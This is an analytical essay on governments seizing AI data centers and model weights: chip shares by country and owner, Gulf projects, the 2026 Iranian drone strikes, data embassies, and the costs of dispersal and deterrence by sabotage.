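Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese laboratories have had to work for years with older or weaker hardware. Their position is a little like that of a party that seizes AI hardware and cannot buy replacements.

Chinese AI developers have remained close to the leaders. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia had made for China. The run took about two months. American officials had banned sales of the H800 in 2023, but the ban did not affect the chips DeepSeek already had. In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, on its export blacklist. A little over a year later, SemiAnalysis named GLM and Kimi, another Chinese model, among those behind a surge in the use of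 open models.

The restrictions still hamper Chinese companies. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* describes rising prices for a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, which suggests that these companies badly want more computing power. Their success so far is evidence that a shortage of computing power delays a capable laboratory by months but doesn't stop it.

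This is only a partial test. Chinese companies could buy some weaker American chips legally, rent better ones in other countries, obtain smuggled ones and use chips made in China. They also kept their researchers and learned from work published abroad. A Gulf state or a faction under a strict embargo might have few of these advantages. But the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek V3 are a tiny fraction of what a party that seized Abilene would have.

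### Months or years

Six months after a seizure, the site would still have about half its starting share of frontier scale. If the decisive period came in the first months after someone built AGI, obsolescence would hardly protect MacAskill's smaller founders. If it lasted three years or more, a seizing party that could get no new chips would have only 1–3% of its starting share, and would probably depend on other people's algorithms too. The founders can't know beforehand which case they will face. AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the period to a few months without new hardware.

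Obsolescence also constrains only a party that cannot buy new chips. An embargo could cut off a Gulf state, or a faction that its own government opposed. The United States would be in a much stronger position, because American chip companies could keep supplying the sites it had seized.

Even the United States needs foreign manufacturers, though. TSMC depends on Dutch machines, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory attached to advanced chips. The Netherlands and South Korea are both founders in MacAskill's plan, so they could slow the supply of new chips if the Dutch stopped servicing the machines and the South Koreans withheld memory. But the American company Micron makes similar memory, and stocks in the supply chain might last for months. The chips already installed in Texas would keep running.

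## Where AI data centers stand and who can reach them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The other 18% is in the rest of the world, which includes all eight of MacAskill's smaller founders.

### Chips by country and by owner

This estimate comes mainly from customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that the method works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip there is little more than half as powerful as the world average.

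An older method adds up the clusters that companies and governments have disclosed. On this basis, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, estimates that in May 2025 the United States had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters and China had 14%. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds, because China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* fills some of the gaps with satellite images and building permits. It tracks 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026.

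Counting by owner requires different evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips each manufacturer sold and divides them among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. By its estimate, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

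| What the estimate counts | Date | Method | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power by country | Acquired since 2022, published October 2026 | Customs and production records | 72% | About 10% |
| Known AI clusters by country | May 2025 | Public reports of individual clusters | Almost 75% | 14% |
| Computing power by owner | End of 2025 | Chip sales divided among buyers | 71% for five companies | Just over 5% |

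The two American figures, 72% by country and 71% by owner, are close only by coincidence. The 72% includes chips in Texas or Tennessee that belong to smaller American companies or to foreigners. The 71% excludes those chips but includes Microsoft's chips in Europe and Amazon's in the Gulf.

Smuggling explains much of the difference between the Chinese figures. If Google's 5 million H100 equivalents are a quarter of the world's total, the total is about 20 million, and Chinese companies own about 1 million. That count omits smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Adding them raises China's share to about 8%. The count also omits chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, where China controls neither the hardware nor its owner.

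Because ownership is concentrated, an American president could quickly reach most of the world's AI computing power through orders to five companies. The smaller founders have few such companies and little hardware on their own territory. Phillips-Robins et al. estimated that less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing was in the European Union, and knew of no major AI cluster operating in Australia or South Korea.

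### What a home state can do from a distance

Richardson and colleagues call a data center's operator a "jurisdictional hook" because its nationality gives its home government a legal basis for acting on a data center in another country. They examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value, and 56% of those described as AI projects. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total and almost none of the AI projects, though Chinese data were scarce.

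Richardson and colleagues combined their result with a figure of 54% for the share of computing capacity on American soil. They estimated that 76% of the world's capacity was within American legal reach, or up to 80% for AI data centers. The 54% describes large cloud data centers of all kinds. Epoch AI's newer figures for AI chips suggest a higher total. If 72% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and 10% is in China, and American companies run between 56% and 75% of the rest, then 82–86% is within American legal reach. The 75% is the American share of projects whose operator Richardson and colleagues could identify. Their data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf projects.

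A dispute over emails shows how a claim of this kind becomes control. In 2013 American investigators got a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won in an appeals court. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it, and the government got a new warrant. Microsoft could retrieve the emails from the United States, so the government never needed the Irish police. It still depended on Microsoft to comply, and the company had resisted for more than four years while it thought the law was on its side.

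An order to a company can have similar effects on an AI data center. The operator's engineers on another continent may be able to copy out the weights, lock out customers or shut down the control plane, but they can't remove the racks if the host state's police stop them, or keep the site running if the host cuts off its electricity. The home state therefore has most influence over what the company can do remotely, while the host has most influence over what requires people or power on site.

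The host government and the company's home government can each weaken the other's control over the data center. The host can arrest local employees for obeying a foreign order, require a local partner to share the administrator passwords, or cut the outside connections before it seizes the site. The home government can fine the parent company or jail its executives. A company under pressure from both would probably obey the government that could do it more harm, which for an American cloud company is usually the United States.

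### The Gulf campuses

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to become major hosts of American-designed AI hardware. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the Emirates and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia. Only a small part of this planned capacity has become working hardware.

The largest project is a ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi, which President Trump helped unveil on 15 May 2025. The Emirati company G42 is to build it and several American companies are to help operate it, according to a US Commerce Department statement quoted by Epoch AI. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is a project of G42 with OpenAI, Oracle and others, who planned to open an initial 200 megawatts in 2026. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser, so the Emirati government could begin a takeover of the site through one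 of its own officials.

Saudi Arabia's main company for AI data centers is Humain, which belongs to the state's Public Investment Fund. During Trump's visit in May 2025, Nvidia said it would supply Humain with 18,000 of its GB300 processors at first and several hundred thousand over five years.

Washington approved far fewer chips than the announcements implied. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. A rack holds 72 of these processors and draws over 100 kilowatts, so 35,000 would need about 490 racks and 50 megawatts or more, around 1% of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. If each processor equals about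 2.5 H100s, as Abilene's do, 35,000 would have roughly 9% of Abilene's computing power.

Licensed chips have not necessarily been delivered. Microsoft gave one of the clearer accounts of hardware actually in the Emirates, writing in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there. It had licenses to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more.

The security terms mainly concern China. The Emirates promised to align their rules with American ones to keep chips from forbidden buyers, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers. G42 and Humain had to accept security and reporting requirements to get their licenses. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. These terms govern who may use the chips and where the chips may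 go. They don't provide for American soldiers to guard the data centers, and the operator's guards depend on the Emirati police and army for help.

The terms also apply differently depending on who owns the chips. If the Emirates took over Microsoft's servers, Microsoft would have a claim for expropriation, subject to the gaps in treaty coverage described earlier. But G42 would own the chips it bought under its own license. If the Emirati government put those chips to a forbidden use, it would break an authorization scheme without taking anyone's property. There would be no owner to compensate, and Washington's remedy would be to withhold the next shipment.

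That threat has force because a Gulf state that wants to stay near the frontier will need new chips every year, the kind of continuing need that Vernon thought would protect an investor. But the reported division of chips weakens it. If American companies received 400,000 chips a year and G42 received 100,000, then after one year the government could seize at once as many chips as G42 would otherwise receive in four years. After two years, it could seize eight years' worth. The future chips it gave up would be better than the ones it seized, but the temptation to seize would grow as more chips were installed.

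The Emirates and Saudi Arabia also rely on the United States for weapons and air defense, so a seizure would endanger those as well as their chip supply. A Gulf government that still felt it needed American protection would have good reason to leave the servers alone. It might decide differently if it lost confidence in that protection, or if the AI system on the site seemed more valuable than the alliance.

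### Iran's drone strikes of 1 March 2026

On 1 March 2026, during an American military campaign against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors report that Iran struck two in the Emirates and damaged the third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, and the fire suppression systems also caused water damage, according to Brookings. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

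Iran damaged these buildings without ever having custody of them. Premise 3 of the argument that custody wins is that a custodian can keep everyone else's force out. Amazon, its two host states and the American forces in the region together failed to keep Iran's force out of at least three sites. A data center is easy to damage because it is large, hard to hide and dependent on exposed equipment. Brookings notes that an attacker can stop a large cluster by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators.

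The United States could use the same method if a Gulf state seized an American company's data center. Destroying the transformers would keep the state from using the site, without the United States having to capture it. This would be a poor remedy for the owner, who would lose the hardware altogether. It also wouldn't stop the state from using any weights it had already copied to another site. Repairs could eventually bring the data center back, so the United States would have to keep striking it or rely on a shortage of replacement parts.

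Such a threat is credible mainly between enemies. Washington would hesitate to bomb a partner that hosts American forces, and MacAskill's smaller founders could not realistically bomb Texas. The strikes also matter to the host government, because it would take over the defense of any site it seized. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground halls, jamming and air defenses as possible protection, but doubts they would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones.

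### The American dispute over building abroad

Companies build in other countries partly because it can be faster. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center and found that a one-year delay would cost its owner about $543 million, more than 5% of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. They estimated that a project took about 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates and 24 months in the United States. A war that delayed Emirati projects by 18 months would drop the Emirates from first place to fourth among the ten countries they compared.

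The location of customers also matters, because some services need quick replies and some countries' laws require companies to process certain data inside their borders.

On 20 November 2026, President Trump, who had announced the Gulf agreements himself, threatened to penalize companies that build AI data centers abroad. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper 2026, Associated Press) reports that he said the government would not let data centers go abroad because "China will take all of them". He promised "tremendous penalties". *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey 2026) quotes a milder version from the same news conference, in which companies could still build abroad but would pay a "tremendous tax".

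Trump gave no details of his plan and said he had not yet told his own officials about it, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, points out that only Congress can impose federal taxes, and Democrats had just won control of it. At home, voters favored limits on data center development in 52 of 53 ballot measures.

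Trump's reason is a version of the argument that whoever holds the hardware controls it, but China is unlikely to be the one to seize it. China has no army near Abu Dhabi and could more plausibly obtain the computing power by smuggling chips out or renting them through intermediaries. The host government is the party that could seize the site.

A heavy tax would still bring more hardware under American custody as well as American legal claims, and it would undercut Bostrom's hope of protecting his company by keeping some of its data centers and weights abroad. This may appeal to an owner worried about foreign governments. The industry group NetChoice argues that a data center inside the United States has the Constitution's protection, including "due process before seizure". That compares favorably with China, but it is a right of the owner against the American government and gives other countries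 no say over how that government uses the hardware.

Ten days after Trump's remarks, Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*, an article in the legal journal Just Security, that the answer was global partnerships. They also urged companies and politicians to rebuild Americans' trust in AI. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had supported building abroad before this dispute. It argued that the United States should actively promote its computing infrastructure overseas to keep its lead, and proposed partnerships to bring Brazil and India closer to Washington. It also proposed using AUKUS, the American security pact with Britain and Australia, to get around domestic bottlenecks and keep the benefits of building at large scale.

 

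Phillips-Robins and his co-authors prefer a coalition of democracies to heavy reliance on the Gulf. They cite Gulf governments' ties to China, their interest in surveillance and the danger of war. They also doubt that the region has enough electricity. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. A 5-gigawatt campus running constantly would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, more than 5% of the Gulf total.

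Their case for hosting AI data centers also explains why Washington might worry about other countries doing so, even allies. A host can tax a data center, inspect it and decide who may use it. They compare a country or bloc that has a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure to OPEC's oil exporters. They think even a single-digit percentage could let a host do serious harm if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. They cite a forecast that AI data centers will draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The Abu Dhabi campus alone could account for almost 5% of that.

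Brookings treats this leverage as a risk to the United States. A host country could use it in a diplomatic dispute without seizing anything, and moving the hardware elsewhere would be slow and expensive. The United States might also have to promise to defend the sites, much as its dependence on Taiwan's chip factories gives it a stake in Taiwan's defense. Brookings asks which workloads belong in which jurisdictions, and under what conditions, rather than concluding that companies should build only in the United States.

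The answer depends partly on what a host would gain by seizing each kind of site.

| Workload | Commercial reason to build abroad | What a seizing host could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Faster access to land and power | Chips, unfinished weights, and perhaps training code and data |
| Running a private model for customers | Quick replies and local data rules | Chips, and finished weights if it can read them |
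| Running an open-weight model | Quick replies and local data rules | Chips, but no secret weights |

Brookings is most concerned about sites that develop frontier models. But companies have a stronger reason to be near customers when serving models than when training them, and a site that serves a model needs its full trained weights. A rule that kept training at home but let companies run their best models anywhere would leave the weights, their most valuable files, in data centers abroad. Sealed hardware would reduce this risk, and running only older or open models in less trusted countries would reduce it further.

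### Data embassies

Some governments try to limit the host country's power by treaty. A data embassy is a set of servers to which the host grants legal privileges like those of a foreign embassy. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to create the first in 2017, to keep copies of Estonia's essential state records where an invader could not reach them. The servers are in a Luxembourg government data center, but Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's space or search its data without Estonia's permission.

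In April 2025, Saudi Arabia proposed a broader scheme in a draft law. It would let foreign governments have data centers in the kingdom under their own laws, and would give private companies' customers some protection under foreign law. This could reassure a government that wanted to use Saudi electricity without exposing its data to Saudi courts.

These privileges limit what the host may lawfully do, but its police can still enter by force. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police forced their way into Mexico's embassy in Quito and arrested Jorge Glas, a former vice president to whom Mexico had granted asylum. Mexico broke off relations and sued Ecuador at the International Court of Justice, but Glas still went to prison. A raid on a data embassy could be just as quick, and the host could keep a copy of any data it found even if a court later made it return the servers.

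The host can also do a good deal without entering.

| What the host does | Would embassy status forbid it? | What the host gains |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the electricity or network cables | Only if the agreement guarantees these services | It can stop the site but not use it |
| Holds spare parts at customs or refuses visas | Depends on the agreement | A slow decline in the site's output |
| Arrests local employees | Usually not, unless they have immunity | Perhaps passwords and technical help |
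| Enters and takes the machines | Yes | The chips, and any weights it can read |

Turkey cut off outside power to Incirlik Air Base. An air base can run on generators for days, but a large AI data center would soon run out of fuel for them.

Estonia can accept these weaknesses because its servers in Luxembourg hold backups. It can encrypt the files, keep the keys at home and keep using the originals if Luxembourg breaks the agreement. An AI data center is more exposed because the model's weights are in use there, and its owner loses the service as soon as the machines stop.

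Embassy status could still discourage a seizure. If the American part of the Abu Dhabi campus had it, a raid would break a promise to the US government as well as start a dispute with a company. Emirati officers might hesitate to obey an order to enter, and Washington would find it harder to treat the raid as a commercial matter. That protection depends on the United States wanting to enforce it, and it would not protect the other countries in MacAskill's project if Washington and the host agreed to exclude them.

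## What spreading data centers across countries achieves

Both proposals would spread the hardware across countries so that no single government could seize all of it. Bostrom would have the AGI company keep data centers and model weights in several countries, as far as security allows. He thinks the US government would be less tempted to confiscate the company if it knew that important assets abroad would be out of its reach. MacAskill's plan, as Forethought outlines it, puts half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The United States gets half partly as a concession to get it to join and partly because electricity is cheaper there.

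MacAskill's draft treaty is looser than his outline. It puts the second half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so the treaty, read literally, would allow every data center to be in the United States.

### Five equal sites

If a company runs the same model at five equal sites, each in a different country, and one host government seizes its site, that government gets 20% of the chips and the owner keeps 80%. But every site needs the complete weights to run the model, so the government also gets the whole model unless sealed hardware protects it. The government can then run a quarter as many copies as the owner, each just as capable.

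Spreading data centers across countries also gives more governments a chance to take the weights. Suppose each host country has a 5% chance of seizing its site at some point, independently of the others.

| | One site | Five sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some government gets the weights | 5% | 23% |
| Chance that the owner loses every chip | 5% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Average share of chips lost | 5% | 5% |

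Spreading data centers across countries protects computing capacity much better than it protects the secrecy of the model. A company that cared mostly about secrecy would do better with one site in the safest country it could find.

The figures are based on the assumption that the sites face separate dangers, which is often untrue of neighbors. Iran's drones hit Amazon facilities in both the Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March 2026. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in September that the data centers were still offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon was telling customers to abandon them and offered no date for recovery. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that some customers' data was permanently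 lost. A customer with a current copy in Ireland could have started again there, but one whose only backup was in the other Gulf country might have lost both copies.

### When the seizing party already holds half

If the United States seized the project's American sites, it would get half the chips and a complete model. The other founders would keep the other half. But if the split key always required American consent, they might have no model to run on their chips.

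The two halves would not stay equal for long, because the United States could add other chips on its own territory. That territory has about four times as much AI computing power as all the countries outside the United States and China combined. Tadepalli's model implies that, with equal research labor, a fourfold advantage would make American software progress about 1.9 times as fast (4⁰·⁴⁵).

The foreign half would also have to keep working through the first day of a seizure. If an American company ran it, Washington could order the company to lock the foreign sites remotely before anyone entered a building in Texas. Keeping weights abroad does not help if the company's American staff can retrieve them, as Microsoft could retrieve the emails it stored in Dublin. The foreign sites would need operators from other countries, with their own passwords and control software.

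Dispersal can still deter a seizure if it prevents the seizing party from being the only one with the model. Suppose sole control is worth 100 to the United States, its share in an intact project is worth 60, and a model that the other founders can also run is worth 50. Let *q* be the chance that the foreign sites keep working. Seizing the American half is then the better choice if

100(1 − *q*) + 50*q* > 60

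which is true whenever *q* is below 80%. The foreign sites therefore have to be very likely to survive. If the American lead in chips made the shared model worth 70 instead of 50, seizure would pay even if they were certain to survive.

### Threats the other founders could make

The eight smaller founders could also threaten to retaliate. To deter a seizure, the threat has to be believable, and the retaliation has to take effect before whoever seized the system gets what they wanted from it. The retaliation should also be proportionate, because few people believe a threat to start a war over a broken contract.

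| Response to an American seizure | Credible? | Fast enough? | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing the company's local sites | Fairly, since local police could do it | Yes, within days | Yes |
| Withholding chipmaking machines and memory | Partly, since it would hurt their own exporters | Probably not, since stocks could last months | Yes |
| Closing their markets to the AI | Partly | Only if the seizing party needs the revenue | Yes |
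| Cyberattacks on the seized sites | For small attacks | Yes, but the damage may be temporary | Usually |
| Bombing the seized sites | No | Yes | No |

Bostrom mentions the first of these responses, counter-seizure, only as a last resort. It can put the foreign sites out of reach of American orders if the host acts before the company locks them, but it does not affect the sites in Texas. The host could also rent out the chips and pay the proceeds to the shareholders whom Washington had expropriated. If it kept the chips for itself, those shareholders would lose the foreign assets too.

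Counter-seizure also requires someone to decide that the United States has broken its commitments. A host that wanted the company's chips could claim that even a temporary export order, like the one that suspended Fable 5, was a breach. An agreement could leave the question to a tribunal, but the hosts would lose most of their speed by waiting for a ruling.

MacAskill lists several economic threats that could persuade the United States to join, including withholding chips and lithography machines, supplying China instead, and banning citizens from working on American AI projects. He says these threats may not need to be very credible because joining his plan would require fairly little of the United States. That reasoning does not apply after a seizure, when the founders would be asking the United States to give up sole control of AGI, and it would accept far more harm before agreeing. Supplying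 China would hurt the United States more than the other economic threats, but the founders might then have two superpowers to fear.

Governments could save time by deciding in advance how to respond. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks its AI infrastructure. The detailed plan would be largely secret, and the public statement would be shorter and deliberately vaguer. The founders could do the same, for example with a Dutch law requiring ASML to stop servicing American machines once inspectors lost access to the Texas site, unless parliament voted to continue. The United States would then have to pressure parliament into voting to stop the cutoff.

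### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it gain a monopoly on superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state could start by covertly interfering with a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and then bomb data centers. If that failed, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

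To keep such attacks from turning into a general war, the three propose that states make their readiness to attack widely known, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack as the start of something larger. States should also improve their cyberweapons so that they don't have to use bombs, and build data centers far from cities. Inspections and jointly held off-switches could later replace some of the spying and sabotage.

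Critics doubt that the threat is credible. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He had earlier criticized the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They think a superpower might take the risk if the rival's AI was plainly improving itself very quickly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

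Threats of smaller attacks are easier to believe, but the attacks may achieve little. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, argues that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it, because developers can restart from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. An attack that disabled the same share of American AI chips would leave 89% running.

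MIRI also warns that AI could automate AI research and improve itself too quickly for a rival to notice and react. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the process would take months to years under most projections. They add that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because protecting a project against it diverts money and effort from research. But a saboteur still has to know when to act, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal suggests.

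The same uncertainty makes it hard to say what would justify an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can deter too. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. Mazarr fears that vague lines would leave each side watching the other with near-paranoia, ready to strike because of a misreading.

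This objection is weaker when the threat is meant to deter a seizure, because soldiers entering a data center, or inspectors losing access to it, are much easier to recognize than a model becoming dangerous. A quieter takeover, in which the operator keeps the same staff but starts taking orders from the Pentagon, would again be hard to recognize.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney gives rough estimates for the case in which China threatens the United States. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence at 70%. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out effective sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI development by six months or more. The estimates are personal judgments,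 but they show that a series of fairly likely steps can be unlikely overall.

Sabotage is also hard to combine with the other safeguards in MacAskill's plan. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that projects would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Delaney says supporters of MAIM should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity, while MacAskill wants very strong security to protect the weights. Dispersal adds another problem, because stopping the whole project would mean attacking sites in several countries that had done nothing wrong.

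Mazarr would instead have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and hide, disperse and harden their own infrastructure so that a first strike could not succeed. He argues that the Cold War did not become open war because both sides could retaliate after being attacked. This is also what the smaller founders need from their foreign sites. But hardening sites in Texas would also make them more difficult to disable if the United States seized them.

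Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that better chips and algorithms would make even a working threat of sabotage temporary, and that the threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it.

China is the government most able to carry out such a threat against the United States, but it has no particular reason to protect MacAskill's founders. It might sabotage the shared project as readily as a seized one, in which case the threat would give Washington no reason to leave the project intact. Shareholding of the kind Bostrom describes could change this. If China owned a large stake in the AGI company, it would lose money by sabotaging the company, but much less once Washington had confiscated its shares.

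### Shareholders with political power

Bostrom relies more on influential shareholders inside the United States, who would lose money in a confiscation. He compares them to the prominent local families that multinational companies bring in as co-investors before building something expensive in a country with unreliable courts. Broad ownership of public companies would give many influential people a stake. By his figures, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares, and three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies.

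This safeguard acts before a seizure, when persuasion can still work, and it does not require the United States to accept a foreign kill switch. A president would also struggle to threaten thousands of wealthy citizens one at a time, the way he could threaten the eight smaller founders.

But a government can divide the shareholders. It could pay Americans the full market price and foreigners nothing, or leave everyone's shares alone and take over only the decisions about how to use the AI. Investors who expected AGI to multiply the company's value would still object to being paid today's market price, but those who mainly wanted steady dividends might welcome a government that guaranteed them.

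Argentina's oil company YPF had local co-investors of the kind Bostrom describes. Petersen, the shareholder that lost its stake when YPF's dividends stopped, belonged to the Eskenazi family, who were close to former president Néstor Kirchner. The government of Kirchner's widow and successor did not formally take the family's shares, but the family's connections did not prevent the takeover of YPF or protect the family's investment.

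Large profits also create opponents. Bostrom concedes that people who owned no part of a wholly private AGI company might come to resent it. He suggests that governments and pension funds hold some of the shares, and that the company provide some of its tools free or at cost. This might reduce demands for confiscation, but the more the company earned, the more a government could offer voters by taking it.

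Spreading data centers across countries increases the number of countries where property rights would have to hold. Bostrom's reply to the objection about China assumes reliable assurances for investors, so it does not cover an American company's data center in a country that offers none. Where courts are weak, influential shareholders may even be a liability, because an investor powerful enough to protect a company may also worry the ruler. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. Its investors reportedly included relatives of senior political figures, and press accounts suggested that this was one of the government's reasons.

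### What dispersal costs

The main disadvantage is weaker security, because each new site needs its own administrators and technicians, who work under the host country's laws. MacAskill lists weaker information security among the drawbacks of involving more countries. Bostrom raises a similar worry about an international laboratory whose staff come from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection.

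Adding a host country can also expose the project to that country's wars. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes Iran's strategy as responding to military force by inflicting economic pain. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the Emirates are rethinking how and where to build their 5-gigawatt project. Tom's Hardware reports that the country is considering underground data centers, though Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest sites are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily.

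Spare capacity becomes cheaper as the number of sites grows. To maintain full service after losing any one site, an owner needs 100% more chips than the service requires with two equal sites, 25% more with five, and 11% more with ten. But smaller sites lose some economies of scale, and most founders pay more for electricity than the United States does. More sites also mean more copies of the weights, so although using many sites is the cheapest way to protect capacity, it is among the riskiest for keeping the weights secret.

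Spreading data centers across countries gives customers quicker replies from nearby sites, but training one model across several sites is harder because they have to keep combining their updates to the model. If each site sent a full two-terabyte update every 30 seconds, it would need a connection of more than 500 gigabits a second. Sending updates once an hour would reduce this to about 4.4 gigabits a second, but the sites' copies of the model would diverge between updates, which can make training less efficient.

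Shared control also slows decisions. MacAskill fears that bureaucracy could let competitors overtake the project, or lead to mistakes that end in losing control of the AI. He also wants the project to be able to pause, and thinks even a few months could be hugely valuable. A pause has to work at every site, but a Dutch data center that can keep running against Washington's orders can also keep running after the founders vote to stop. If each of five hosts independently had a 95% chance of obeying, there would be a 77% chance that all five would obey.
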